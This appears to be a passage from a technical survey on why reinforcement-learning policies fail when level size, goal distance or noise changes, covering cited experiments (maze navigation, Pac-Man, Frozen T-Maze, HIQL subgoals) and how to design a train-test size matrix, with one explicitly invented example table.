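Evidence is just as lacking for goal ranges. Chiu and colleagues trained robot arms on the standard range and tested them on ranges 5 and 10 times as large. The plain agent scored 0.87 for pushing on the first and 0.52 on the second. They did not train an arm on the widest range and test it on the standard one. Beyond training policies on the wide range, such a test would need little extra work.

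### Pac-Man after training on harder mazes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide related evidence in *Where It Breaks*. They trained a language model with 9 billion parameters to play Pac-Man from a text description of the maze, using reinforcement learning in seven stages of increasing difficulty. At each stage, they tested it with 96 attempts on eight layouts not in the training set.

Training on the fourth and fifth stages had stopped by the time the model moved to the seventh. Its results on both still improved during the seventh stage:

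| Stage | Before the move to stage 7 | After 86 more updates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91 of 96 | 96 of 96 |
| 5 | 83 of 96 | 96 of 96 |

Practice on hard mazes therefore helped with easier ones. But the model had already trained on the easier stages, so this is weaker evidence than a test in which the easy variant is new. Two versions of the model from the seventh stage cleared 77 and 61 of 96 games at that stage, but none of 96 at a harder eighth stage, which had a larger maze of a different shape and 192 pellets instead of 118.

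### Trained in mazes, tested in the open

The clearest evidence that hard training can leave a gap comes from Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*. They trained policies for a simulated wheeled robot that detects obstacles with a laser scanner and can drive at up to 3 metres per second. Four programs generated the maps:

- The sparse generator scatters obstacles in open space.
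- The maze generator builds corridors with right-angled turns, then removes some of the walls.
- The graph generator connects random points with passages that meet at irregular angles.
- The tile generator, which uses a method called Wave Function Collapse, combines open areas, narrow corridors and scattered obstacles.

Jestel and colleagues trained one policy on each of four map generators and a fifth on all four. They repeated the training three times and tested every policy on 1,000 maps per generator. An attempt ended when the robot reached the goal, hit something or 51.2 seconds passed. The maps were 10 to 20 metres wide for every generator, so the experiment tests layout rather than size.

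These are the average success rates in per cent. The last column includes the standard deviation across the three training runs.

| Trained on | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Tile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 ± 1.4 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 ± 3.5 |
| Graph | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 ± 3.3 |
| Tile | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 ± 2.2 |
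| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 ± 1.1 |

The next table divides the failures into collisions and timeouts, in that order.

| Trained on | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Tile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.5 / 0.0 | 96.7 / 0.0 | 50.3 / 0.1 | 49.3 / 0.2 | 49.2 / 0.1 |
| Maze | 9.4 / 6.0 | 2.8 / 22.1 | 5.0 / 29.5 | 17.4 / 40.7 | 8.7 / 24.6 |
| Graph | 6.4 / 0.0 | 29.0 / 20.1 | 0.7 / 2.5 | 12.6 / 6.9 | 12.2 / 7.4 |
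| Tile | 1.3 / 0.0 | 18.9 / 22.3 | 3.9 / 2.6 | 1.7 / 4.9 | 6.4 / 7.4 |
| All four | 0.9 / 0.0 | 4.2 / 19.1 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 2.9 / 3.9 | 2.2 / 6.2 |

Transfer from mazes to sparse maps worked far better than the reverse. The sparse-trained policy drove straight towards the goal and crashed in nearly every maze. The maze-trained policy succeeded on 84.6 per cent of sparse maps, higher than its score in mazes.

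The maze-trained policy's score on sparse maps looks like successful transfer only when taken alone. The policy trained on sparse maps succeeded on 99.5 per cent of them, and all the other policies scored above 93 per cent. Training in mazes, where success rates were lowest, was therefore the worst preparation for the easiest maps.

Jestel and colleagues attribute part of the problem to speed. The maze-trained policy had learned to drive at a speed that suited corridors. When there were no walls near the goal, it overshot the goal and circled it until time ran out.

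Circling cannot account for the whole gap, because on sparse maps the maze-trained policy crashed in 9.4 per cent of attempts and ran out of time in 6.0 per cent. It also ran out of time in 22.1 per cent of the mazes it had trained for, where dead ends are a likely cause. Jestel and colleagues identified the circling from the robot's paths but do not report how many timeouts it caused.

On sparse maps, the tile-trained policy did less than one percentage point worse than the policy trained on them. Its own training maps included open areas, so it had already trained on the situations that sparse maps contain. The policy trained on all four generators did about as well as the specialist on every kind of map, although it split the same total amount of training among the four. In this experiment, adding easy maps to the training set barely reduced performance.

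### From four steps to one

A shorter task can also require something that a longer one doesn't. Huang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *MaskHarness-WAM*, trained robot policies on demonstrations of a two-armed robot moving four identical-looking objects in a specified order. They then tested the policies on moving just one of four blocks and stopping.

The movement is familiar, but stopping after one object is new, because in every demonstration the robot stopped only after placing the fourth. A policy that has learned this sequence well could move the right block and still fail by reaching for another.

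π0, one of the models from the LIBERO-PRO tests, scored 0 per cent, as did Fast-WAM and MaskWAM, which learn to predict future camera images as well as actions. The fourth method, Huang and colleagues' system, succeeded every time. It adds a separate program that splits the instruction into steps, marks the next object in the camera image and checks whether each step is complete. The program also determines when to stop, so the policy it controls only has to move one object at a time.

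Each method had only four trials, too few to estimate any success rate precisely. The three methods were also unreliable on the task they had trained for. In a test with four blocks in new orders, π0 moved the first block correctly in at most 11 of 25 trials, and Fast-WAM in at most 7. At those rates, π0 would fail all four trials about 10 per cent of the time and Fast-WAM about 27 per cent, even if stopping caused no difficulty. Huang and colleagues do not separate failures to stop from failures to move the right block.

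When the task was shortened from four objects to three, success rose in four of the six comparisons for the three methods, stayed the same in one and fell by two trials in the other. MaskWAM's success rate on blocks rose from 8 to 56 per cent, and π0's on test tubes rose from 20 to 60 per cent. Each of these figures comes from 25 trials. The four-object tests used unfamiliar orders, which may have made them harder.

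None of these policies were trained with reinforcement learning. The experiment shows how a shorter task can fall outside the training data, but it is not evidence of how often reinforcement-learning policies fail this way.

### Training without noise for a noisy test

Training on a hard variant can be a mistake even when the goal is to do well on that variant. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found that agents trained without noise often scored higher in a noisy game than agents trained with the noise. The name comes from tennis, where a player might learn the basics better indoors than in the wind.

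Bono and colleagues wrote small grid versions of three Atari games, Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. They listed every possible state of each game and calculated the probability of moving from one state to another. To make a noisy version, they added random numbers to these probabilities:

p′ᵢⱼ = ( |S| pᵢⱼ + δᵢⱼ ) / ( |S| + Σⱼ δᵢⱼ )

Here pᵢⱼ is the original probability of moving from state i to state j after a given action, |S| is the number of states and δᵢⱼ is the noise. Before each game, the program draws new noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

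For example, take a game with four states in which an action leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. If the noise values are 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and 0, the calculation is:

| Next state | Original probability | 4 × probability + noise | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The action now sometimes leads to state 3, which was impossible before. In Pac-Man, this might mean that a ghost jumps to a square it could not normally reach.

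The experiments covered 60 variants: 33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. They differed in layout, noise level and the behaviour of the ghosts or the computer's paddle. The total includes variants without noise, so it is not the number of times the effect appeared.

For each condition, Bono and colleagues trained 500 agents for 1,000 games each. The agents were tabular, meaning they stored a separate value for every combination of state and action instead of using a neural network. One group trained in the original game and the other in the noisy version, and both were tested in the noisy version.

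On one Pac-Man layout, the agents trained without noise scored higher at both noise levels. This held for both Q-learning and SARSA, and for two ways of choosing exploratory actions. Results were similar on other Pac-Man layouts and in Pong and Breakout. The effect also occurred with more meaningful changes, such as ghosts that teleport or a computer paddle that follows the ball, although the advantage was smaller in Pong.

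### Why noise-free training sometimes helped

To look for an explanation, Bono and colleagues compared the state-action pairs that the two groups of agents had explored. They measured what share of all the pairs tried had been tried by only one group. This share was almost zero on a Pac-Man layout where noise-free training was better, and large on another layout where training with noise was better. The same difference appeared on average across the Pac-Man and Pong variants.

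This suggests that noise-free training is enough when the noisy game rarely leads to unfamiliar situations. If the noise often leads to situations the agent has never seen, the agent needs to train in them. Transfer from hard to easy levels also requires that the test situations occur in training.

The relationship is fairly weak, however. The rank correlation between the difference in exploration and the difference in reward was 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong, where 1 would be a perfect match. The positive sign is also puzzling, because Bono and colleagues subtract the noise-trained agents' reward from the other agents' reward, so the correlation should be negative if large differences in exploration favour training with noise.

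Similar exploration explains why noise-free training might do no harm, but not why it would be better. It may be better because noise makes learning less stable. Suppose an action is worth 85 on average, because it usually earns 100 but occasionally ends in a loss of 200, and the alternative is worth 70. Q-learning moves its estimate a fraction of the way towards each new result. If that fraction is a tenth, one loss lowers the estimate from 85 to 56.5, and the agent prefers the worse action until four good results have brought the estimate back above 70. An agent that trains without the noise avoids this setback. Bono and colleagues did not test this explanation.

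The experiments do not show how a change in size affects a policy, because the noise altered what happened after each action while the layout stayed the same between training and testing. A tabular agent could not be tested on a larger grid anyway, because it has no stored values for that grid's states. Bono and colleagues also leave open whether their conclusions extend to deep reinforcement learning.

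The noise experiments tested simple-to-complex transfer, from a game without noise to one with noise. They did not test agents trained with noise on the original game.

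## Why do policies fail when the scale changes?

Some networks fail on larger levels because of a fixed limit, such as the number of planning repetitions. Most failures have less obvious causes, of which there are at least four. Small errors can accumulate over a longer route. The values of good and bad actions can become too similar to rank. The policy can rely on cues that hold only on its training paths, or it can distinguish so many situations that most of those in a larger level did not occur in training.

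A success rate alone cannot distinguish these causes, but other tests can. The clearest results concern value estimates. One simulated robot reached 1.4 per cent of the distant goals in a large maze. With the same policy, it reached 78.6 per cent when given nearer subgoals along the way.

### Small errors over a long route

Suppose a policy makes the right decision 99 per cent of the time, and any wrong decision ends the attempt. Its chance of success over n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which falls from 82 per cent over 20 steps to 13 per cent over 200, even though the policy is no worse at any single decision on the longer route.

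*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a similar argument for policies that copy an expert. If the policy errs with probability ε at each step, its first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If it never recovers, it loses the reward for the remaining H − t + 1 steps of an H-step episode. When errors are rare, the expected loss is about εH²/2. At ε = 0.001, the policy loses an average of 0.2 steps' worth of reward in a 20-step episode and 19 in a 200-step one, about ninety times as much.

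The deviation can grow faster when actions are continuous, as with a robot's joints. In a worst-case construction from *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), it grows by a factor of 17/16 per step until it reaches a ceiling. At that rate it more than triples over 20 steps, and without the ceiling it would grow more than 100,000-fold over 200.

These figures depend on what happens after an error. On open floor, a wrong step usually sets the agent back only one square. A policy that moves forward 99 per cent of the time and backward 1 per cent gains 0.98 squares per step on average, so it covers 200 squares in about 204 steps and will almost always succeed if the step limit allows some extra steps. In Sokoban, some errors can't be undone. If one error in ten is irreversible and the others have almost no effect, a 1 per cent error rate gives about 82 per cent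 success over 200 steps, the same as over 20 steps when every error is irreversible.

A policy also has to recover from its own mistakes. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the usual problem with imitation learning: a small error takes the robot into a state that the expert rarely visited, where the policy is more likely to make another error. A reinforcement-learning policy practises recovering from its mistakes, but only in levels of the training size.

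To test for accumulating errors, a researcher can start the policy at several points along a long route, keep the same final goal, and measure how often it completes the next 20 steps correctly. If the rate is 82 per cent everywhere, the policy will complete ten stretches in a row about 14 per cent of the time (0.82¹⁰), and accumulation explains the whole decline. If the rate is lower far from the goal, there is another cause as well. If the policy has a memory, the researcher should first lead it along the route to each starting point, because otherwise its memory would be blank and the test would change more than the starting position.

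Another test is to teach the policy to recover from its mistakes and see whether the problem goes away. DAgger, a standard imitation-learning method, runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state it reached, and adds the answers to the training data. Robots often carry out several actions before observing again, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* uses a variant of DAgger to test whether this helps mainly by reducing accumulated error. However, correction data cannot always help. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in some environments the loss grows with H², where H is the episode length, even if the learner can consult the expert during training.

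### Values that are too close to rank

Many agents choose actions, or train their policies, by comparing estimated values. With a discount factor γ and a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, a goal d steps away is worth γᵈ. A wrong step and the step back add two steps to the trip and reduce its value to γᵈ⁺². The difference, γᵈ(1 − γ²), shrinks as the goal gets further away.

The table uses γ = 0.99. For the last column, suppose each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.005.

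| Steps to the goal | Value of the direct route | Value with the detour | Difference | Chance of ranking the detour higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.886 | 0.0180 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.593 | 0.0120 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.359 | 0.0073 | 15% |
| 200 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.0027 | 35% |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.0064 | 0.0001 | 49% |

Here the error rate itself rises with distance. The same network that chooses almost perfectly at 10 steps is close to guessing at 500.

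The calculation depends on when the reward arrives. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) derives the shrinking difference for cases where good and bad behaviour earn identical rewards until the agent reaches the goal. A reward for each step of progress would immediately distinguish good behaviour from bad.

If the discount factor is raised to γ = 0.999, the detour lowers the return by 0.0020 at 10 steps and 0.0016 at 200. These differences in return are now similar in size, but the one at 200 steps is even smaller than before. The similarity may matter more than the size. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes that low discount factors work badly because the differences vary so much in size from one state to another. It rejects two simple versions of the idea that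 small differences are harmful in themselves.

Removing the discount does not guarantee that a policy will work at longer distances either. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a one-dimensional example in which the value is minus the distance to the goal, and the estimation error grows in proportion to that distance. A step towards the goal always leads to a value 2 higher than a step away. But if the error is 1 per cent of the value, the wrong step gets the higher estimate about 24 per cent of the time at 200 steps from the goal, and practically never at 10.

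### The same policy with nearer subgoals

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in HIQL, the method from an earlier section that trains one policy to pick subgoals and another to move towards them. In many of their simulated robot mazes, HIQL succeeded in less than 20 per cent of attempts. When they kept the movement policy but replaced the subgoal policy with an oracle that always gave the centre of the next maze cell on the shortest path, success rose to around 90 per cent.

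To find out why the learned subgoals were so poor, they then checked whether the estimated value rose, as it should, along near-optimal routes of 250 to 2,000 steps. The estimates closely matched the true values near the goal, but beyond a certain distance they often ranked states in the wrong order. These ranking errors train the subgoal policy to prefer subgoals that lead away from the goal.

Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, raised success rates in a similar way without an oracle. Their program samples states from the training data, uses the agent's own value function to estimate the distances between them, and searches for the shortest path to the goal. It heavily penalises long hops, where the estimates are least reliable. The agent then receives subgoals from this path that are within its reach. These are HIQL's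 success rates in the giant mazes:

| Robot | Training trajectories | HIQL alone | HIQL with nearer subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Short | 0.0% | 80.9% |
| Four-legged | Short | 1.4% | 78.6% |
| Humanoid | Short | 4.4% | 78.1% |
| Point | Long | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| Four-legged | Long | 65.0% | 65.8% |
| Humanoid | Long | 16.0% | 85.3% |

Even with subgoals, the robot has to cross the whole maze and has the same chances to stumble, so accumulating movement errors cannot explain most of the failures after training on short trajectories. A planning-invariant policy would have gained nothing from the subgoals. The four-legged robot trained on long trajectories gained almost nothing from them, so its remaining failures probably have another cause.

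The distance estimates are also less consistent over long ranges than short ones. Opryshko and colleagues measured how far the estimates violated the triangle inequality. Among states that were all close together, the average violation varied with the learning method but was at most 3.1 steps. Over all states, it was more than 570 steps.

Giving the policy nearer subgoals can help diagnose the failure as well as fix it. If the policy then succeeds, it can move competently and the problem lies in its long-range guidance. For agents with a value function, checking whether the values are in the right order along a known route is a more direct test.

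These experiments used the same mazes that the training data came from, so they test the effect of distance separately from the effect of unfamiliar surroundings. In a new and larger maze, both can cause errors.

### Longer steps and the loss of detail

One remedy is to treat k steps as a single step when learning values, so that a distant goal is fewer updates away. Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, show why no single k suits every distance. With a reward of −1 per step, the advantage of a subgoal that brings the agent Δ steps closer to a goal d steps away is

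A = γ^((d − Δ)/k) × (1 − γ^(Δ/k)) / (1 − γ).

The first factor is small if k is too low for the distance. The second is small if k is so high that it blurs the difference between the two states. For γ = 0.99 and a subgoal 25 steps closer, the formula gives:

| k | Goal 50 steps away | Goal 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

For small Δ, the best k is approximately −d log γ, which here is about one hundredth of the distance. Dutenhefner and colleagues checked this in trained networks by measuring, at each distance from the goal, the rank correlation between a subgoal's estimated advantage and the actual progress it brings. In a point maze, the correlation for k = 1 fell to about zero at a distance where larger values of k still gave a useful ranking. The best k rose with distance in every environment they tested.

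Dutenhefner and colleagues' method trains one value function for many values of k, the number of steps each update spans. Its average success rate on OGBench was 25 percentage points higher than HIQL's and 7 points higher than that of Ahn and colleagues' method, which uses a single k for each environment. But discounting is probably not the whole problem. According to Dutenhefner and colleagues, Ahn and colleagues found that changing the discount to give the same effective distance did not produce the same improvement as updating over k steps.

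### When distant training goals harm nearby ones

Training on distant goals can also make a policy worse at reaching nearby ones. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, trained policies on goals at various distances and then gave them all optimal subgoals at the same short distance. Policies trained by plain imitation did much worse if their training goals had been further away. The decline was smaller for reinforcement-learning policies, and its size depended on the learning objective.

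Their explanation is that a distant goal reveals less about the next action. A robot can put three objects in place in six different orders and end with the same arrangement. A picture of that arrangement does not show which object the robot in the data picked up first, but a picture taken a few seconds after it started does. Training on distant goals therefore does less to make a policy use the goal. Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly small changes in the goal affected the chosen action. The effect was weaker in policies trained on more distant goals, even when the test goal was close.

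This complicates the subgoal test. If nearer subgoals do not help, errors in movement may be accumulating, or the policy may have learned to depend too little on the goal. Changing the goal while keeping the state fixed helps to distinguish the two, because in the second case the action will hardly change.

### Cues that hold only on the usual path

In the cheese mazes, the researchers created the misleading cue by always putting the cheese in one corner. A policy can also create such a cue through its own behaviour. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding.

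The main example is the Frozen T-Maze, a small grid world with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. The agent can see its own location at every step, but it sees the signal showing which goal is correct only at the start. It earns 1 for reaching the correct goal, loses 1 for reaching the wrong one and loses 0.1 per step.

A trained agent can forget the signal and still earn the full reward, although the task seems to require remembering it. The agent always goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then follows a separate path to each goal, so its location reveals what the signal was from the second step onwards.

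In the test, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower paths. The correct goal stays the same, but an agent that relies on its location now heads for the wrong one.

The formal definition compares two situations. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the policy uses. The policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

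or if the same mismatch occurs in the probabilities of what happens next. The left side is the expected reward when the policy's own behaviour led to Φ(s). On the right, "do" means that an outside intervention sets Φ(s), whatever happened earlier. An agent that reaches the green goal by its usual path earns 1. An agent that someone places there earns 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

Suau and colleagues trained ten agents with PPO, which learns only from the latest policy's experience, and ten with DQN, which also reuses older experience from a buffer. PPO's return on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as the agents settled on their preferred paths. DQN remained optimal in both versions of the maze. When they cut its buffer from 100,000 steps to 10,000, its performance on the ice also declined, because the buffer soon held only recent, very similar paths.

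More varied experience helped. With the small buffer, DQN kept its performance on the ice if 10 per cent of its actions remained random. Making 20 per cent of PPO's actions random also preserved its performance in this maze, but random actions were not always enough in another environment, Key2Door.

In Key2Door, the agent collects a key near the start of a corridor and opens a door at the end. It cannot see whether it has the key, but after training it always has the key by the third cell, so it can use its location to tell. In the test, it starts near the door without the key, and PPO's performance again declines. Relying on location would also fail in a longer corridor with the key in the tenth cell. From the third cell on, the agent would act as if it already had the key, and it might walk past the key.

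The icy maze shows how to test for this. The researcher pushes the policy off its usual route in an environment of the training size, then lets it continue. If the policy fails on a route that was possible in training, size is not the cause, although a larger level will often expose the same weakness by forcing new routes. The researcher can also test checkpoints from throughout training to see whether the score on unusual routes first rises and then falls, as it did with PPO.

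Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic settings. Their environments are small grids designed to demonstrate it.

### A separate policy for each level

A policy can also recognise individual training levels and learn a separate route for each. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with mazes where blue tiles lead to the goal and the agent sees only the adjacent tiles. One training maze has a short cut that does not follow the blue tiles. If a new maze looks the same from the starting square, an agent that has memorised the short cut will probably try the same route and miss the goal.

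They measure this with the mutual information between the policy and the level, I(L; π), which is high when the agent's actions reveal which level it is in. For training and test levels from the same distribution, the gap in average return has an upper limit:

gap ≤ √( 2D² × I(L; π) / |L| ),

where |L| is the number of training levels and D is the width of the range of possible returns. With 200 equally likely levels, I(L; π) can be at most log 200, or 5.3, so the gap is at most 0.23 D. With 20 levels, the limit is 0.55 D. Neither figure applies to a size test, because larger levels come from a different distribution.

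Garcin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the current level from the network's internal state, using agents trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game. The classifier was right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for guessing. Across games and training methods, the amount of information about the level in the internal state had a correlation of 0.6 with the gap between training and test scores.

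This test needs no new levels, but a high score does not prove that the policy uses the information the classifier found. Reducing that information is not a reliable remedy. Training mainly on the levels that were hardest to identify cut the classifier's accuracy to 19 per cent and gave the smallest gap, but it also gave the worst test scores because the agents learned less overall.

Garcin and colleagues had more success with a generator that learns from 512 MiniGrid levels and produces similar ones, keeping patterns such as moss tending to be near the goal and lava further away. On 216 levels with nine times the area of the training levels, agents trained this way solved three times as many as agents trained with the next best method. This is good evidence that more varied training helps, but weaker evidence that memorising levels causes the failures, because the competing methods that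 generated their own levels often broke the moss-and-lava pattern, and their agents did poorly even on the original training levels.

### Too many distinctions

The agents in the Frozen T-Maze discarded information they later needed. A policy can also fail by keeping too much information. If it treats every position as a separate case, most positions in a larger level will be new to it, even where the right action is the same as before.

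*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) develops a theory of this problem around a version of the children's game "hot and cold". The agent moves up, down, left or right on an infinite grid called the warm-cold lattice. It never sees its position. After each move, it learns only whether it moved closer to the goal (warm) or further away (cold). It starts within three steps of the goal in training and n steps away in the test, for example 10, 50 or 100.

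Suppose the goal is 30 squares to the right and 20 up. The agent tries up and gets "warm", then tries right and gets "warm" again. These two signals place the goal up and to the right, which is equally useful whether the goal is 3 or 300 squares away. According to Mustakim and Lehnert, eight abstract states, one for each direction of movement, are enough for the agent to find the goal in near-optimal time from any distance.

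An abstraction in this theory is a function φ that maps everything the agent has seen and done in an episode to one of a limited number of abstract states. The main theorem limits how much return the agent loses in the test, compared with the best possible policy:

loss ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ [ approximation error + out-of-distribution estimation error ]

The approximation error measures how badly the abstract states predict rewards and transitions in the test task. It is large if φ merges histories that lead to different outcomes. The out-of-distribution estimation error measures how much the abstract rewards and transitions differ between the training task and the test task. Each error has the form

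reward mismatch + (γ/2) × V_max × transition mismatch,

where V_max is the largest possible return. The sum covers two ways of weighting states, by how often the optimal policy visits them in the test and by how often the agent's policy does.

The limit is very loose as a numerical guarantee. If γ is 0.99 and the maximum reward per step is 1, V_max is 100. An average transition mismatch of 0.01, with no other error, already gives a limit of 99, and no policy can lose more than 100. The theorem is mainly useful for separating two reasons for failure.

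### How much history should the agent keep?

In Mustakim and Lehnert's experiment, the agent received the last k actions and observations rather than the eight-state abstraction itself. With four actions and two possible observations, there are up to 8 such histories for k = 1, 64 for k = 2 and 4,096 for k = 4.

When the agent started 50 steps from the goal, it made far more mistakes with one or two steps of history than with four, because such a short history often does not show which direction the goal is in. With more than four steps, mistakes increased again. A long history nearly identifies an exact position, and many of the histories in the test had never occurred within three steps of the goal. When the agent encountered one of these, it chose at random.

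The agent made more mistakes when it started farther away, but their number grew no faster than the distance. Mistakes are also much easier to correct in this lattice than in Sokoban or a maze full of dead ends, because the agent can usually tell from the next observation that it went the wrong way, and it can step back.

A simplified calculation shows why more abstract states cause more gaps. Suppose there are N abstract states, training visits T of them at random, and the frequencies of visits in training and test are independent random draws. The expected share of test visits that go to a state never seen in training is

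(N − 1) / (T + N − 1).

With T = 1,000, this share is 0.7 per cent for 8 states and 80 per cent for 4,096. Real training and test tasks are related, so the true share could be much lower.

Approximation error has the opposite trend, falling as N grows, but the formula for it is less secure. In Mustakim and Lehnert's corollary, the error falls as 1/N^|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, but the lemma behind it gives N^(−1/|A|) for rewards. With four actions, doubling N would divide the error by 16 under the corollary's formula but reduce it by only 16 per cent under the lemma's. The lemma's limit for transitions does not fall once N exceeds three. The experiment supports the idea that an intermediate number of abstract states works best, but the proof does not establish the exact curve.

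### Can an agent learn the right abstraction?

The theory takes the abstraction as given and does not cover how to find one. It also assumes that training and test are parts of the same environment, with the same rules and rewards, and differ only in where the agent starts. The theorem applies to a policy that is already optimal for the abstract version of the training task.

In the experiment, a program listed every possible history near the goal, used the agent's true position to work out the best action, and stored how often each action was best, with no trial-and-error learning. Mustakim and Lehnert leave learning algorithms to future research, so their results show that a small abstraction can be enough, but not that reinforcement learning will find it.

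ACCEL's agents followed walls in 15×15 mazes, and this behaviour carried over to many 51×51 mazes. This is some indirect evidence that a policy can learn abstract states that still apply at a larger scale. But Parker-Holder and colleagues inferred the wall-following rule from the agents' paths and did not identify abstract states in their networks.

A researcher can test whether a policy makes too many distinctions by checking where its mistakes occur. Mustakim and Lehnert counted mistakes separately for histories in the stored list and histories missing from it, and the missing histories accounted for the increase in mistakes beyond four steps. A neural network has no such list, so the nearest equivalent is to train it again with a shorter memory or less position information. If its score stays the same at the training size and rises on larger levels, the original policy was probably distinguishing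 situations that it should have treated alike.

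## How should a size or goal-range test be designed?

The tests in the previous section look for the cause of a failure, so they are worth running once a size test has found one. A good size test trains agents at several sizes and tests every agent at every size, including sizes larger and smaller than the one it trained on. It changes one quantity at a time. It also includes agents trained directly on the test sizes, because a score of zero on a large grid means little if no agent can learn that grid.

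In the Pac-Man experiments by Wang and colleagues, the model cleared most games at the seventh stage and none at the eighth. Several things changed between those stages, so the result does not show which change caused the failure.

### Three training sizes and five test sizes

DoorKey, the MiniGrid task with a key, a locked door and a goal, can serve as an example. One group of agents trains on 6×6 grids, another on 8×8 and a third on 12×12. Every agent then runs with frozen weights on 5×5, 6×6, 8×8, 12×12 and 16×16 grids, so each training size has at least one smaller and one larger test size. MiniGrid includes all these sizes except 12×12, which the researcher has to create. All the agents have the same 7×7 view, so their networks can run on every grid.

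The results form a train-test matrix. The success rates below are invented to show how to read one.

| Trained on | 5×5 | 6×6 | 8×8 | 12×12 | 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 97% | 98% | 71% | 24% | 6% |
| 8×8 | 90% | 95% | 96% | 63% | 31% |
| 12×12 | 62% | 78% | 88% | 85% | 67% |
| The test size itself | 99% | 98% | 96% | 85% | 40% |
| Nothing (random actions) | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

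A row shows how one group's success rate changes with environment size, but the difficulty of the task changes with size too. For agents trained at 12×12, the success rate falls from 85 per cent at that size to 67 per cent at 16×16, and some of that fall might occur for any agent, whatever size it was trained on.

Each column compares different agents on the same levels. At 5×5, agents trained at 12×12 score 62 per cent and agents trained at 5×5 score 99, so the 12×12 agents failed to transfer to an easy grid. At 16×16, the 12×12 agents score 67 per cent and agents trained at 16×16 score only 40, so training on a smaller grid worked better than training on the test grid. Testing only larger grids would not reveal the failure at 5×5, and the comparison at 16×16 needs a baseline trained at that size.

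The generalisation gap, a common measure that uses only the row, is the training score minus the test score. Kirk and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to test scores, because a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero and because the test levels may be harder. In the table, random actions never solve a 16×16 level, but they look better by this measure than the 12×12 agents. Their gap is 5 points between 6×6 and 16×16, while the 12×12 agents have a gap of 18 points between their own size and 16×16.

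Filling every cell takes little compute, because testing takes far less than training. Testing the three groups of agents fills all fifteen cells in the first three rows. Only the 5×5 and 16×16 baselines need extra training.

### An earlier matrix with nine cells

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar matrix for six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Each task had three versions:

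- In D, physical parameters such as length and mass kept their default values.
- In R, the simulator drew each parameter at random from a range around the default.
- In E, it drew each parameter from two ranges just outside the one in R.

For a pendulum, the length was 1 in D, between 0.75 and 1.25 in R, and either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in E. Packer and colleagues trained and tested agents on all nine combinations, then summarised five of them in three scores:

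| Trained on | Tested on D | Tested on R | Tested on E |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Default | Extrapolation | Extrapolation |
| R | – | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
| E | – | – | – |

The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of the success rates in its three cells, which penalises a single bad result. Success rates of 60, 40 and 5 per cent have an ordinary average of 35 but a geometric mean of 23, and one zero makes the score zero. "Interpolation" here means an in-distribution test, on the same range as in training.

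Averaged over the six tasks, PPO scored 78 per cent on default, 71 on interpolation and 48 on extrapolation. For a simulated one-legged robot, the scores were 86, 40 and 10. The decline is partly due to the test's design, because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that agents trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E.

A size test should differ from this scheme in three ways. First, it should report the cells that the summary scores leave out, including all those where agents trained on a wider or more extreme range are tested on a narrower one. Packer and colleagues mention in a footnote that agents trained on R sometimes did better on D than agents trained on D itself, and none of the three scores can show this.

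Second, it should report results below and above the training range separately. E combines the two. In the DoorKey example, averaging the 6×6 agents' 97 per cent at 5×5 with their 6 per cent at 16×16 would give 52 per cent, which does not describe their performance at either size.

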